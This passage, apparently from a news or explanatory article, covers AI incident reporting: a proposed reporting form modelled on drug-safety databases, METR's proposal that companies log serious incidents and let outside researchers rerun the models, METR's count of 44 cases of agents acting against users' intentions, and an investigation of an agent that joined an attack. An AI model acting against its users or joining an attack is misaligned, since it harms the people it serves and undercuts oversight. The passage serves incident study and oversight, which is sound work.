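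Drug-safety databases also do not record how many people took a drug, as Loke and colleagues point out. A reporting form for AI could avoid this weakness by including a field for the number of runs in similar use. It could also collect the model version and a saved copy of the context.

Under METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, companies would log all of the worst incidents and give independent researchers enough access to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Researchers might also train models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI provided far more records than outsiders usually see, but it had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could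 not rerun any agent from the point where it decided to join the attack.
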